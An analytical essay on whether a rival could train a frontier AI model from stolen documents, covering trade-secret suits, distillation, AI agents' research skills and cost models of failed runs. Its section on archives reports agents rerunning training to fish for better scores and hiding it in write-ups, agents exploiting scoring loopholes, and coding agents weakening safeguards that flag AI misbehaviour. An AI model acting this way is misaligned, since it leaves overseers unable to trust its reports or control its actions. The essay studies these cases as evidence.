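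Companies can also acquire knowledge by hiring the people who have it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of doing this unlawfully. By the end, its case rested on a recruiting presentation in which a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, allegedly revealed post-training techniques for xAI's Grok 4 model. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 and did not allow xAI to file a revised version, according to *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, published by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specialises in trade secrets. The judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets, and held that passively receiving a secret is not enough to break the law. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1.04 million of its legal fees.

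Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 with much more specific allegations, though they concern hardware. Apple claims that one former engineer downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving, and that an OpenAI executive asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to their interviews. No court has tested these claims yet.

The law treats stolen documents and employees' experience very differently. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Beck Reed Riden cites a 2020 case, won by Apple, in which the court held that hiring someone who remembers a competitor's methods is not theft unless the new employer does something else wrong. A company can therefore often acquire tacit knowledge lawfully by offering someone a job, which is easier and safer than stealing documents, since the person who copies the files may go to prison.

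Some people in the industry think the most valuable secrets are short and explicit. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. Toner likewise writes that such a secret may take only a sentence or two, which a thief could find in a document or chat message. She adds that researchers often carry these secrets to new jobs. If most of a recipe's value is in secrets like these, documents can convey nearly all of it. But Amodei was asking the government for help against spies, so he had a reason to stress how easily secrets could leak.

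In an August 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei said he thought three to six companies could build the most advanced models and had enough capital to keep doing so. He did not say how much of the barrier was money and how much was ability. To explain the business, he used a simplified example in which each year's model costs ten times as much to train as the last. If costs rose that fast, a rival that took a year to master a stolen recipe would have learned to build a model at a tenth of the current scale.

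OpenAI's staff indicated more directly how much easier a second attempt is. According to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 that the model had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort. But Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of its pretraining, thought that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. He said OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, a model of similar quality, with a much smaller team. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that a task becomes "immensely easier" once you know that someone else has done it.

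Paino's estimate gives a rival only limited encouragement. His five to ten people would be OpenAI employees with the company's code, its clusters and the lessons of GPT-4.5, and they could ask a colleague whenever something looked wrong. Selsam's point also applies to outsiders, who don't need to steal anything to benefit from it.

### Chips, tools, distillation and staff

All these teams had help from outside the documents, so it is hard to say how much the documents contributed. Chips improved quickly, for instance. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Most of the difference came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient and cost about the same to rent. Public software also improved, and in 2021, between the two projects, NVIDIA's engineers published a detailed account of how to train very large models.

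Distillation is a particular concern with Chinese developers, because it lets them learn from American models without seeing how those models were trained. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, apparently to collect training material. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, told the *New York Times* in June 2026 that American courts had not settled whether this is illegal and would in any case have little power over conduct in China.

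Toner argues that distillation gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep pace with American ones. A company can use it to speed up or skip parts of training, mostly by generating data, but cannot reproduce a whole model that way. Toner thinks several other factors matter at least as much. Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and Chinese companies may also gain from hacking, insiders and the movement of researchers between employers. Public evidence isn't enough to measure each contribution separately.

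This is a serious problem for measuring what a document is worth by itself. It matters less for predicting what a rival could do, because the rival could also buy newer chips, download the same software, and pay for access to the original company's model. It could also check its own model's answers against the original's during training. The case considered here excludes only staff moving from the original company to the rival. Gopher is therefore weaker evidence about such a rival than its seven months suggest, while DAPO, whose developers report no help from DeepSeek's staff, is a closer match.

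## Whether AI systems can supply the missing know-how

DAPO's developers found the missing parts of DeepSeek's method through their own experiments. A rival starting today could give much of that work to AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs, read the results and continue for hours or days without further instructions. If agents can do that work, the rival has less need for the engineers who wrote the recipe.

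AI companies already use agents for much of their engineering. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. For a rival with stolen documents, three broader categories are enough: carrying out a written method, diagnosing a failing run, and inventing a new method. The recipe spares the rival most of the inventing, so the evidence on the other two matters more.

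### Carrying out a written method

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is the most direct test of carrying out a method. Contestants race to train a small model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using one server with eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. The contest also produced Muon, the optimizer that Kimi K2 and Trinity Large later used. The training script for every record is public, so anyone can see what changed.

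Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these records into tasks. They gave an agent the script of the previous record and told it to match the next one. Some agents also got a description of the change, as pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), as ordinary text, as a short paper, or as a combination of these. The score was the share of the known speed-up that the agent recovered:

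share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time)

If the old record is ten minutes and the new one is eight, an agent that reaches nine minutes has recovered half of the improvement. An agent that makes the script slower gets a negative score.

The four models tested date from early 2025. Without a description, none recovered more than 20% on average. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three descriptions. It recovered 12% to 26% with only the text or only the short paper, depending on how the software organised its attempts. This suggests that working files help an agent much more than a technical report does, but the other models did not show this pattern clearly.

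Two of the side experiments more closely match the situation of someone with a stolen recipe. One record relied on a software tool that came out in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it in training. When Zhao and colleagues supplied an article that explained the tool with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6%. A recipe is worth stealing largely for techniques that outsiders don't know, so a rival's agents would often have to work from unfamiliar instructions like these. In the other experiment, o3-mini had to build each record on top of its own previous script. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third, whereas it recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the correct script. So mistakes compounded quickly, and a rival with the original code would avoid many of them.

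*PaperBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch by writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped break each replication into small requirements, and a language model marked each requirement as met or not met. The best agent scored 21%, and people with doctoral training in machine learning did better on a subset of the papers. The benchmark's creators thank the papers' authors for clarifying their methods and sharing additional materials, so even writing a fair marking scheme took knowledge that the papers did not contain.

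A full PaperBench test is expensive, and *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a cheaper version that marks the code without running it. A high mark on that version would give a rival little confidence, because even code that runs can contain a mistake. The code with SmolLM3's repeated seed ran for a trillion tokens without raising an error.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model can complete half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives METR's figure as about 40 minutes for the best model of 2024 and about 12 hours for one from early 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting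 harder to measure. Agents have since done well on the speedrun too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a project by Prime Intellect, the company that managed Arcee's chips, in which agents searched for better training settings and beat the human baseline. They were optimising freely rather than following a description, so the result isn't comparable with Zhao's scores, but it shows that agents can now handle this kind of code.

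The best recent evidence on whether AI systems can follow an unfamiliar method comes from an experiment with a different purpose. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. During the study, companies released newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Another, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. The researchers also gave the paper's text to an older model, Fable 5. None of the three matched SDPO's original result.

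This is a warning for anyone who hopes an agent can turn a report into a working method. It isn't a clean test of copying, because the task called for something new, which gave a model following the instructions a reason to depart from SDPO. The agents also had only a paper, or a memory of one, and no working code. Fable 5.1 gave up early, which resembles the Glasgow physicists' impatience, and the failures recorded in complete run logs might help correct this.

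Agents seem to do better when the code and the people who wrote it are available. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about these models doesn't mention this work, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the agent did.

### Diagnosing a failing run

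Most of the know-how in the documented training runs went into working out what was wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the only large set of figures on how well agents do this inside a leading company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Work given to agents | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
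| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | October 2026 | 46% (23% in March) |
| Research tasks of four to eight hours | October 2026 | 35% (13% in March) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

The hours are OpenAI's estimates of how long each task would have taken a person, and a task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without anyone intervening. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise may not be purely a gain in ability. People also tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete.

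The 79% doesn't measure the share of faults that agents catch. If something were wrong with the run in 5 out of every 100 checks, an agent that always reported a healthy run would be right 95 times but catch none of the faults. If an agent misses a silent fault like SmolLM3's, the task may look like a success until somebody finds the fault.

The low figure for serving code matters to a copier because this code includes the inference engine, and mismatches between it and the training engine can make reinforcement learning collapse. A rival with different chips would have to change this part of the stolen code. OpenAI's tasks may have been unusually hard, but the rival's might be too.

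Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that some OpenAI teams have dropped the office hours at which colleagues helped with troubleshooting, because agents now do much of that work. This change is at least as informative as the percentages, because office hours, like the laser builders' visits and telephone calls, let someone with a problem talk to someone who has seen it before. If agents can replace office hours, a lot of the knowledge shared there must be recoverable from code, records and general experience. But OpenAI's agents work among the people who built the systems, and those people can correct the agents. Kahn also reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

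Kirgis and colleagues watched agents deal with faults outside such a company. They gave each agent a research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model itself and access to rented chips. In one run, four rented servers kept crashing on start-up because a system directory was missing, and the agent diagnosed and fixed the problem. In the same run, a new result seemed to overturn the agent's main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about error loops expected agents to get stuck in one. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that controlled them, which the researchers had to patch.

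Unlike crashes, many of the worst training faults leave no error message. To find them, an engineer has to suspect a cause and test it patiently and properly, which Kirgis's agents did poorly. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most promising ideas after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked. An agent that looked for a hardware fault this way would often miss the faulty chip, since such a chip can run the same program correctly dozens of times.

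Human engineers also misjudge faults, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4.5 and Marin's did with loss spikes. An agent has the advantage that it can watch hundreds of measurements day and night. From the first training step, it could track the measurements from which Marin's engineers eventually learned that they needed z-loss.

### Inventing a method

Agents do much worse when they have to invent something new. In the main part of Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 knew nothing of SDPO and had 3,000 GPU-hours each to find an equally good technique. Judged generously, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method, but it slowed training considerably. After Epoch AI accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the task's rules, the figure was 15%, and most of this seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

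*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern across many tasks. The researchers examined 252 of the best solutions agents produced to AI development problems and judged only three (1.2%) to be novel. The rest mostly combined established techniques. When agents departed from standard practice, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a better method.

Kirgis and colleagues took their research questions from two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and prose that hid what the agent had done. The reviewers may have been harsh because they knew a machine had written the papers and because they had answered the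 same questions in their own way. But other AI models that reviewed the drafts raised many of the same objections, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

A rival with a recipe can largely avoid this weakness. It already knows which techniques to use, and agents are best at combining known techniques. It also has a target for the loss or the test scores, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer. If anything, the agents' failures make a stolen recipe more valuable, because a rival whose agents could invent equally good methods would have no reason to steal one.

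Copying a recipe can still require a little invention. Motif's engineers adapted QK-Clip, for example, and Arcee's changed how they balanced experts. Both teams were modifying a known method and could measure whether the change had fixed the problem. Agents are much better at that kind of problem than at open-ended research, but these two came up in the middle of expensive projects, with little room for trial and error.

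### Which models a rival could use

OpenAI's figures describe its own agents, which a rival with stolen documents may not be able to get. The rival's safest choice is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, because the documents would never leave the rival's own computers. The rival could also train the model further on those documents.

This caution means giving up a few months of progress. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, which is similar to the difference in overall ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity was six to seven months. The general scores behind the four-month estimate don't measure how well a model can debug a training run.

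Going by the general figures, a rival could now privately run a model about as capable as the closed models of late summer 2026. The agents that did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues used a model already available in June. A delay of about four months therefore makes little difference to a year-long project, unless the extra ability arrives just when the training run gets into trouble.

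Closed models are better but less dependable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers found Anthropic's Fable 5 refusing some of their prompts or passing them to a weaker model, which happened 100% of the time on one programming benchmark. Anthropic then withdrew the model temporarily. A closed model's maker can also keep records of what customers send, so a rival would be unwise to upload files stolen from an AI company to such a model, especially one made by that company.

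Price is a smaller obstacle. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Ten engineers using agents at that rate for 33 days, the length of Trinity Large's training run, would spend about $800,000, or 4% of what Arcee spent on its whole project. At the rate of OpenAI's heaviest users, $23,000 or more a day each, they would spend at least $7.6 million.

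### Working from a whole archive

Agents could most help a rival that has stolen a full archive, because they can search all of it whenever something looks odd. They might find a report of an old shuffling bug, for example, that a newcomer would not have thought to look for. If the rival had only a technical report, the agents would have no such records to search.

An agent might also work out why a line of code is there. In an experiment listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on versions that had not yet received them. A fix shows what the programmers changed, but the model had to infer the flaw and how to exploit it. Working out which problem an unexplained line of training code prevents is a similar task, though testing the guess may take many hours on a large cluster.

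Agents would also make secrecy less of a hindrance. If a rival let only a few engineers read the stolen documents, an agent with access to the archive could answer everyone else's questions without showing them the source, although they might still guess it if the answers were suspiciously good.

The strongest reason for doubt is that agents sometimes report success they haven't achieved. In Epoch AI's experiment, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's agents had a score to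 raise and Kirgis's did not. A rival's agents would also have a score to raise, since the purpose of the run is to reach a certain loss or test result.

A copier can check the final claim by testing the finished model on questions the agents have never seen and comparing its results with the original's. False reports along the way are harder to catch. An agent might report that it had compared the outputs of the training and inference engines when it had tried only a few easy cases, and the run could fail weeks later because of a problem everyone thought they had ruled out. Agents with permission to edit code can also interfere with the monitoring. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report from OpenAI in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

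The rival assumed here has competent engineers who can check an agent's work, which the beginners in the biology trial mostly could not do. It is uncertain how many engineers the rival needs. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. The question was hypothetical, and a 40% staff cut would still leave more than half of an expert team.

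These tests are also far smaller than a full training run. The speedrun fits on one server. Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours, about 1% of what SmolLM3's main run used, and SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters. Marin's worst spike came after more than 2 trillion tokens, so an agent that practised only on runs as short as Epoch AI's might never see one like it.

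## The argument that a first attempt would fail, premise by premise

Nobody outside the companies involved has watched a rival train a full-size model from stolen documents, so a forecast has to rest on an argument. The case for expecting the first attempt to fail has four premises:

1. A full-size run succeeds only if the team has knowledge that the documents leave out.
2. The rival cannot get that knowledge from its own staff, public sources or AI systems.
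3. The gap does not show until the full-size run.
4. By then the rival cannot repair the damage cheaply.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. But they aren't independent, because an inexperienced team is more likely to lack the knowledge, miss the warning signs in small trials and botch the repair. All four premises could therefore be true for one rival and false for another. Even if a premise is false, the run can still fail for other reasons, such as unreliable chips.

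### How far the weapons comparison goes

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the weapons programmes, where people with good documents still needed years of work. But the Soviet and British teams succeeded at their first full-scale test, after much more work than planned. If training a model were exactly like building a bomb, we should expect a rival to be slow and over budget but to succeed at the first attempt. Livermore's early failures fit the argument better, but its designers were trying new ideas instead of copying.

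Training is also easier to copy than a weapon. A computer runs stolen code exactly as written, while a machine shop has to interpret a drawing. Small training trials take little time and hardware. Hugging Face can train its one-billion-parameter test model in about a day and a half on a single server, and its engineers ran more than 100 experiments while developing SmolLM3. Los Alamos ran thousands of trials too, but each one used up carefully made parts. Engineers can measure the loss at every step of training, so they can see a run getting slightly worse and go back to a checkpoint, whereas a test explosion destroys the device.

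Training is harder in other respects. A model can seem successful despite a hidden fault, whereas a bomb that doesn't go off has obviously failed. A training program may behave differently on unfamiliar chips, while a metal has the same properties in every country. Training also takes weeks, during which engineers must keep deciding whether to intervene. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on OpenAI's recorded discussion of that model, quotes a staff member's estimate that signs that looked "really bad" turned out to be fine about half the time. A newcomer would waste a lot of time by stopping the run at every such sign, but would miss the real faults by ignoring them all.

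*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from the Soviet case, concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one without it within a few years. The essay expects spying to matter less in AI if progress comes mainly from scale, presumably because scale depends on data centres, which spies can't steal. It also suggests that spies might pass on engineering or tacit knowledge. A rival with only documents has no spy to ask, so in that respect it is worse off than the Soviet Union was.

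### Knowledge missing from the documents

The premise that documents leave out something essential is most plausible for a published summary. DeepSeek's paper on R1 was detailed, yet the team behind DAPO at first scored well below DeepSeek when using the published method. Governments also have reason to treat the unwritten knowledge as valuable. In testimony to an American commission on China, Lohn (2026) lists "the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training" among the things China may want to steal.

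Even an outline can save a rival a lot of work. In 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the most technical secrets were the ones worth protecting, while his critics stressed how much time a rival could save by knowing the general outlines. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin's judgment that the critics were "more right than wrong". A technical report can likewise spare a rival many experiments by showing which approaches work, though it helps much less with carrying them out.

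Working files fill most of that gap, because they contain the fixes for problems the original engineers ran into. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code can convey some insights, so the files may also contain most of what made the original model better than its competitors. With a full archive, the only missing knowledge is the staff's judgement and whatever they took for granted.

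The larger difficulty is that missing knowledge can be useful without being necessary. Arcee trained a 400-billion-parameter model from public knowledge and its own experiments, so training a model of that kind does not require anything known only to another company's staff. That may not be true of the largest runs. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on the same software stack as GPT-4, partly because no single cluster had enough compute, so the run had to use several. A rival that copied such a run would need skills that Arcee did not need.

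### What the rival can supply itself

Whether a rival can make up for the missing knowledge depends more on the rival than on the leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of outsiders catching up quickly without stolen documents. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months, in some cases with several times less training compute.

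These examples show that strong teams can find missing pieces for themselves. We can't tell from them whether such teams succeed at the first attempt, because nobody has counted the failures along the way, and teams that never caught up rarely publish.

The premise is much stronger for a team that has trained only small models. The team can learn the known remedies from public guides and use AI agents to watch its measurements and fix many ordinary errors, but neither has been shown to replace the judgement of someone who has seen long runs go wrong. With only a summary, the team would have to write its own training code and choose its own data mixture. With working files, it would avoid most of that work and would mainly have to run and adapt the code. With an archive, it could answer more of its questions if it knew what to look for.

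The argument fits unfamiliar hardware poorly, because the engineers who wrote the recipe may also lack the necessary knowledge, as DeepSeek's engineers did with Huawei's chips.

### What shows up before the full-size run

Small trials are better at ruling out bad changes than at guaranteeing success. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps in a short trial may not help later. Shorter trials did not reveal Marin's worst spike or SmolLM3's data-loader trouble. OpenAI did several very large trial runs before GPT-4.5 and still had serious problems at the start. According to *GPT 4.5*, a staff member recalled that the projected time to completion was at one point about two years and fell as the team fixed problems.

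But many faults show up at small scale if engineers have something to compare against. For instance, when Hugging Face trained the same small model with and without the suspect code, SmolLM3's repeated seed showed up as a higher loss.

A stolen loss curve would give the rival a comparison of this kind from the first day of its run:

gap = rival's loss − original's loss at the same step

If the rival uses the same data, tokenizer, batch size and schedule, the gap in loss should stay close to zero on average. Different chips round differently, which changes individual steps, but healthy chips shouldn't make the loss persistently worse. Suppose the loss on each batch varies randomly by about 0.02 around its trend. Averaging over 1,000 steps reduces the random part of the gap to 0.02 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.0009. A lasting gap of 0.01 would then stand out, although nobody would notice it on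 a graph of the rival's run alone.

A loss gap as small as 0.01 is worth catching. According to DeepMind's formula relating loss to model size and training tokens, GPT-3's loss would have been that much higher if OpenAI had trained it on 13% fewer tokens. A rival that found such a gap in the first few thousand steps could stop and look for the cause before wasting much compute.

Comparing the loss curves would miss some faults. The curves would match if the original run had the same bug, and contaminated data might not raise the loss at all. The curves also stop being comparable when the recipes differ. Marin's engineers were reassured that their 32-billion-parameter model was well ahead of their other models for the same compute, but it was training on mostly different data, in batches several times larger. The model was in fact learning quickly, but it still became unstable.

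A rival with different training data could compare losses on a fixed piece of text instead. OpenAI's staff said their best text for this purpose was the company's own internal code, because they knew it was not in the training data. Someone who stole that code together with the logs would have both the test and the scores to match. (If the rival used another tokenizer, it would have to compare the loss per character instead of per token.)

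Only an archive is likely to contain all this. With working files, the rival could train a few small models and use them to forecast the large model's loss, as Marin's engineers have done very accurately. If it had only a summary, it would first have to build the whole recipe, and a mistake repeated in all its trials would distort the forecast too.

### The price of a late repair

How much a fault costs depends largely on when the team notices it and how much of the earlier work it can keep:

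share of the run lost = (b − a + r) / D

Here a is the number of tokens at the last usable checkpoint, b is the number when the team goes back to it, r is the number needed to recover, and D is the total for the finished model. The best-documented cases give these results:

| Fault | Tokens lost | Total tokens | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3's repeated seed | 1 trillion | 11 trillion (planned) | 9% |
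| Marin's loss spikes | About 0.03 trillion | 6.44 trillion | 0.5% |
| Marin's discarded final phase | 1.07 trillion | 6.44 trillion | 17% |

Marin's spikes wasted the least training of these problems because the engineers could keep the existing weights. SmolLM3's fault had affected the weights from the start, so no checkpoint was worth keeping.

These figures count against the premise that late repairs are expensive, but they come from teams that found their faults and finished their models. Hugging Face's engineers judged that if they had carried on without fixing the fault, SmolLM3 would probably have performed about as well as its smaller predecessor while using almost twice as much compute, so nearly half the compute would have been wasted. For a rival that never notices a fault, this is a better guide to the loss than the 9% Hugging Face actually lost.

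Some faults also come back after each repair, as the routing problem did in Arcee's first few runs, and a rival with rented chips may run out of time while it still has fixes to try. *Keeping up with the GPTs* assumes that a new training run takes about three months, even for a company that already knows how to reproduce a competitor's innovations. Losing a whole run would therefore seriously delay even a rival that could easily afford the chips.

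A rival with the working files starts with the original team's fixes already in place and mostly needs new ones for things it has changed. If it had an archive, it would also learn which fixes had failed. A rival with only a summary might have to work out a fix itself while its cluster sat idle.

### What a project costs beyond its final run

One can estimate the cost of failure by multiplying the cost of the final run by the compute overhead factor, K, as Ben Cottier did for GPT-3 and its imitators. He estimated that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million and the whole project $49 million, which makes K about 4.1. For OPT-175B, the figures were $1.7 million and $6 million, so K was about 3.5. These ratios rest on an assumption rather than measurements. Cottier assumed that K was around 3, with a 90% range from 2 to 5, though the ratios of his final estimates are somewhat higher. He relied on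 his own intuition and the opinion of a researcher at an AI company, who thought preliminary work would almost certainly take at least half the compute. The researcher would not have been shocked if a team learning from scratch used ten times as much compute on preliminary work as on the final run, which would make K about 11.

Cottier writes that a K of 2 seems to require knowing almost exactly how to succeed at the first attempt. Two smaller projects had an even lower K. EleutherAI spent about a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, so its K was about 1.5. Stella Biderman, one of the main contributors, told Cottier that this was exceptional, because the team had learned a lot from similar smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky. SmolLM3's K was 1.6, even with the restart. Its developers had a proven recipe from their previous model, which is roughly what a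 thief hopes to get from stolen files.

Hugging Face's records show where the extra compute for SmolLM3 went:

K = 1 + experiments + restart and debugging = 1 + 0.42 + 0.17 ≈ 1.6

The restart and debugging used 17% as much compute as the main run. This is more than the 9% of tokens lost because the search for the bug also used chips. Planned experiments still used two and a half times as much compute as the accident. A rival that copied the final recipe, skipped every experiment and then had the same accident would have a K of only 1.17.

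Large companies spend a much greater share of their compute on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute went to the final runs of released models:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
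| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The totals include basic research, synthetic data generation and models the companies never released, so the last column is not K for any one model. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total from investor documents prepared in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and had to guess how the company spread some research costs over time. MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its video models, though that is probably too low because the total still includes video research.

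If a recipe could replace all this exploration, theft might save a rival up to nine-tenths of the cost. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the leaders should already be saving some of that cost by learning what works from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models. MiniMax did spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and both Chinese companies still spent far more on other work. As far as anyone knows, they had no complete recipe to copy, and they were also developing their own ideas. Their spending is therefore better evidence of the limits of learning from public hints than of what stolen files would save.

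### An expert rival and a novice one

Cottier extended his model to cover a team's skill. For a copy of GPT-3 trained on the newer chips available in 2022, his figures amount to

total cost = $0.82 million × K × D / U

where $0.82 million is the cost of one perfect run at the full rental price, D is the fraction of that price the team actually pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that it achieves. Cottier thought a top laboratory might manage a K of 2, a D of 0.3 and a U of 0.5, for a total of about $1 million. His less experienced team had four people with two years' full-time experience between them, on models of a few billion parameters. With a K of 5, a D of 0.63 and a U of 0.3, they would pay about $8.6 million.

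The novices' bill is almost nine times as high. Chip prices account for a factor of 2.1 and have little to do with know-how. The other factor of 4.2 comes from more experiments, more failures and slower code. On these numbers, inexperience raises the cost but doesn't prevent success. Cottier chose the inputs because they seemed roughly reasonable, and was 70% confident that his conclusions were right to within a factor of two.

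The model doesn't show how often a first attempt would fail. A simple calculation can illustrate that, but all its inputs are assumptions, chosen only to show how the quantities interact. Suppose the rival's experiments cost a fraction e of one full run. Each full-size attempt fails with probability p after using a fraction w of a run, and the rival then starts again. The average number of failures before a success is p/(1 − p), so

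average K = 1 + e + w × p / (1 − p)

| | Expert rival | Novice rival |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost of experiments (e) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Assumed chance that an attempt fails (p) | 30% | 70% |
| Assumed share of a run lost per failure (w) | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Succeeds without restarting | 70% | 30% |
| Succeeds with a K of 2 or less | Over 99% | 30% |
| Succeeds with a K of 4 or less | Over 99% | 83% |
| Average K | 1.3 | 2.8 |

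The novice usually fails the strict test, as the argument predicts. But with a K of 4, about what Cottier estimated for GPT-3, the novice succeeds five times out of six. The expert sometimes has to restart but almost never loses much by restarting.

The calculation assumes every attempt has the same independent chance of success. A team that learns from each failure would do better, while one that can't find the fault would keep failing for the same reason, and more money wouldn't help. The calculation also assumes that the rival recognises a failed run, which a novice is less likely to do.

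An archive could considerably improve the novice's chances just by helping it notice failures sooner. Suppose the novice could compare its loss with the original run's and stop a bad run after a tenth of the compute instead of half. Even if each attempt were as likely to fail as before, the novice's average K would fall from 2.8 to 1.8, and its chance of succeeding with a K of 2 or less would rise from 30% to 83%.
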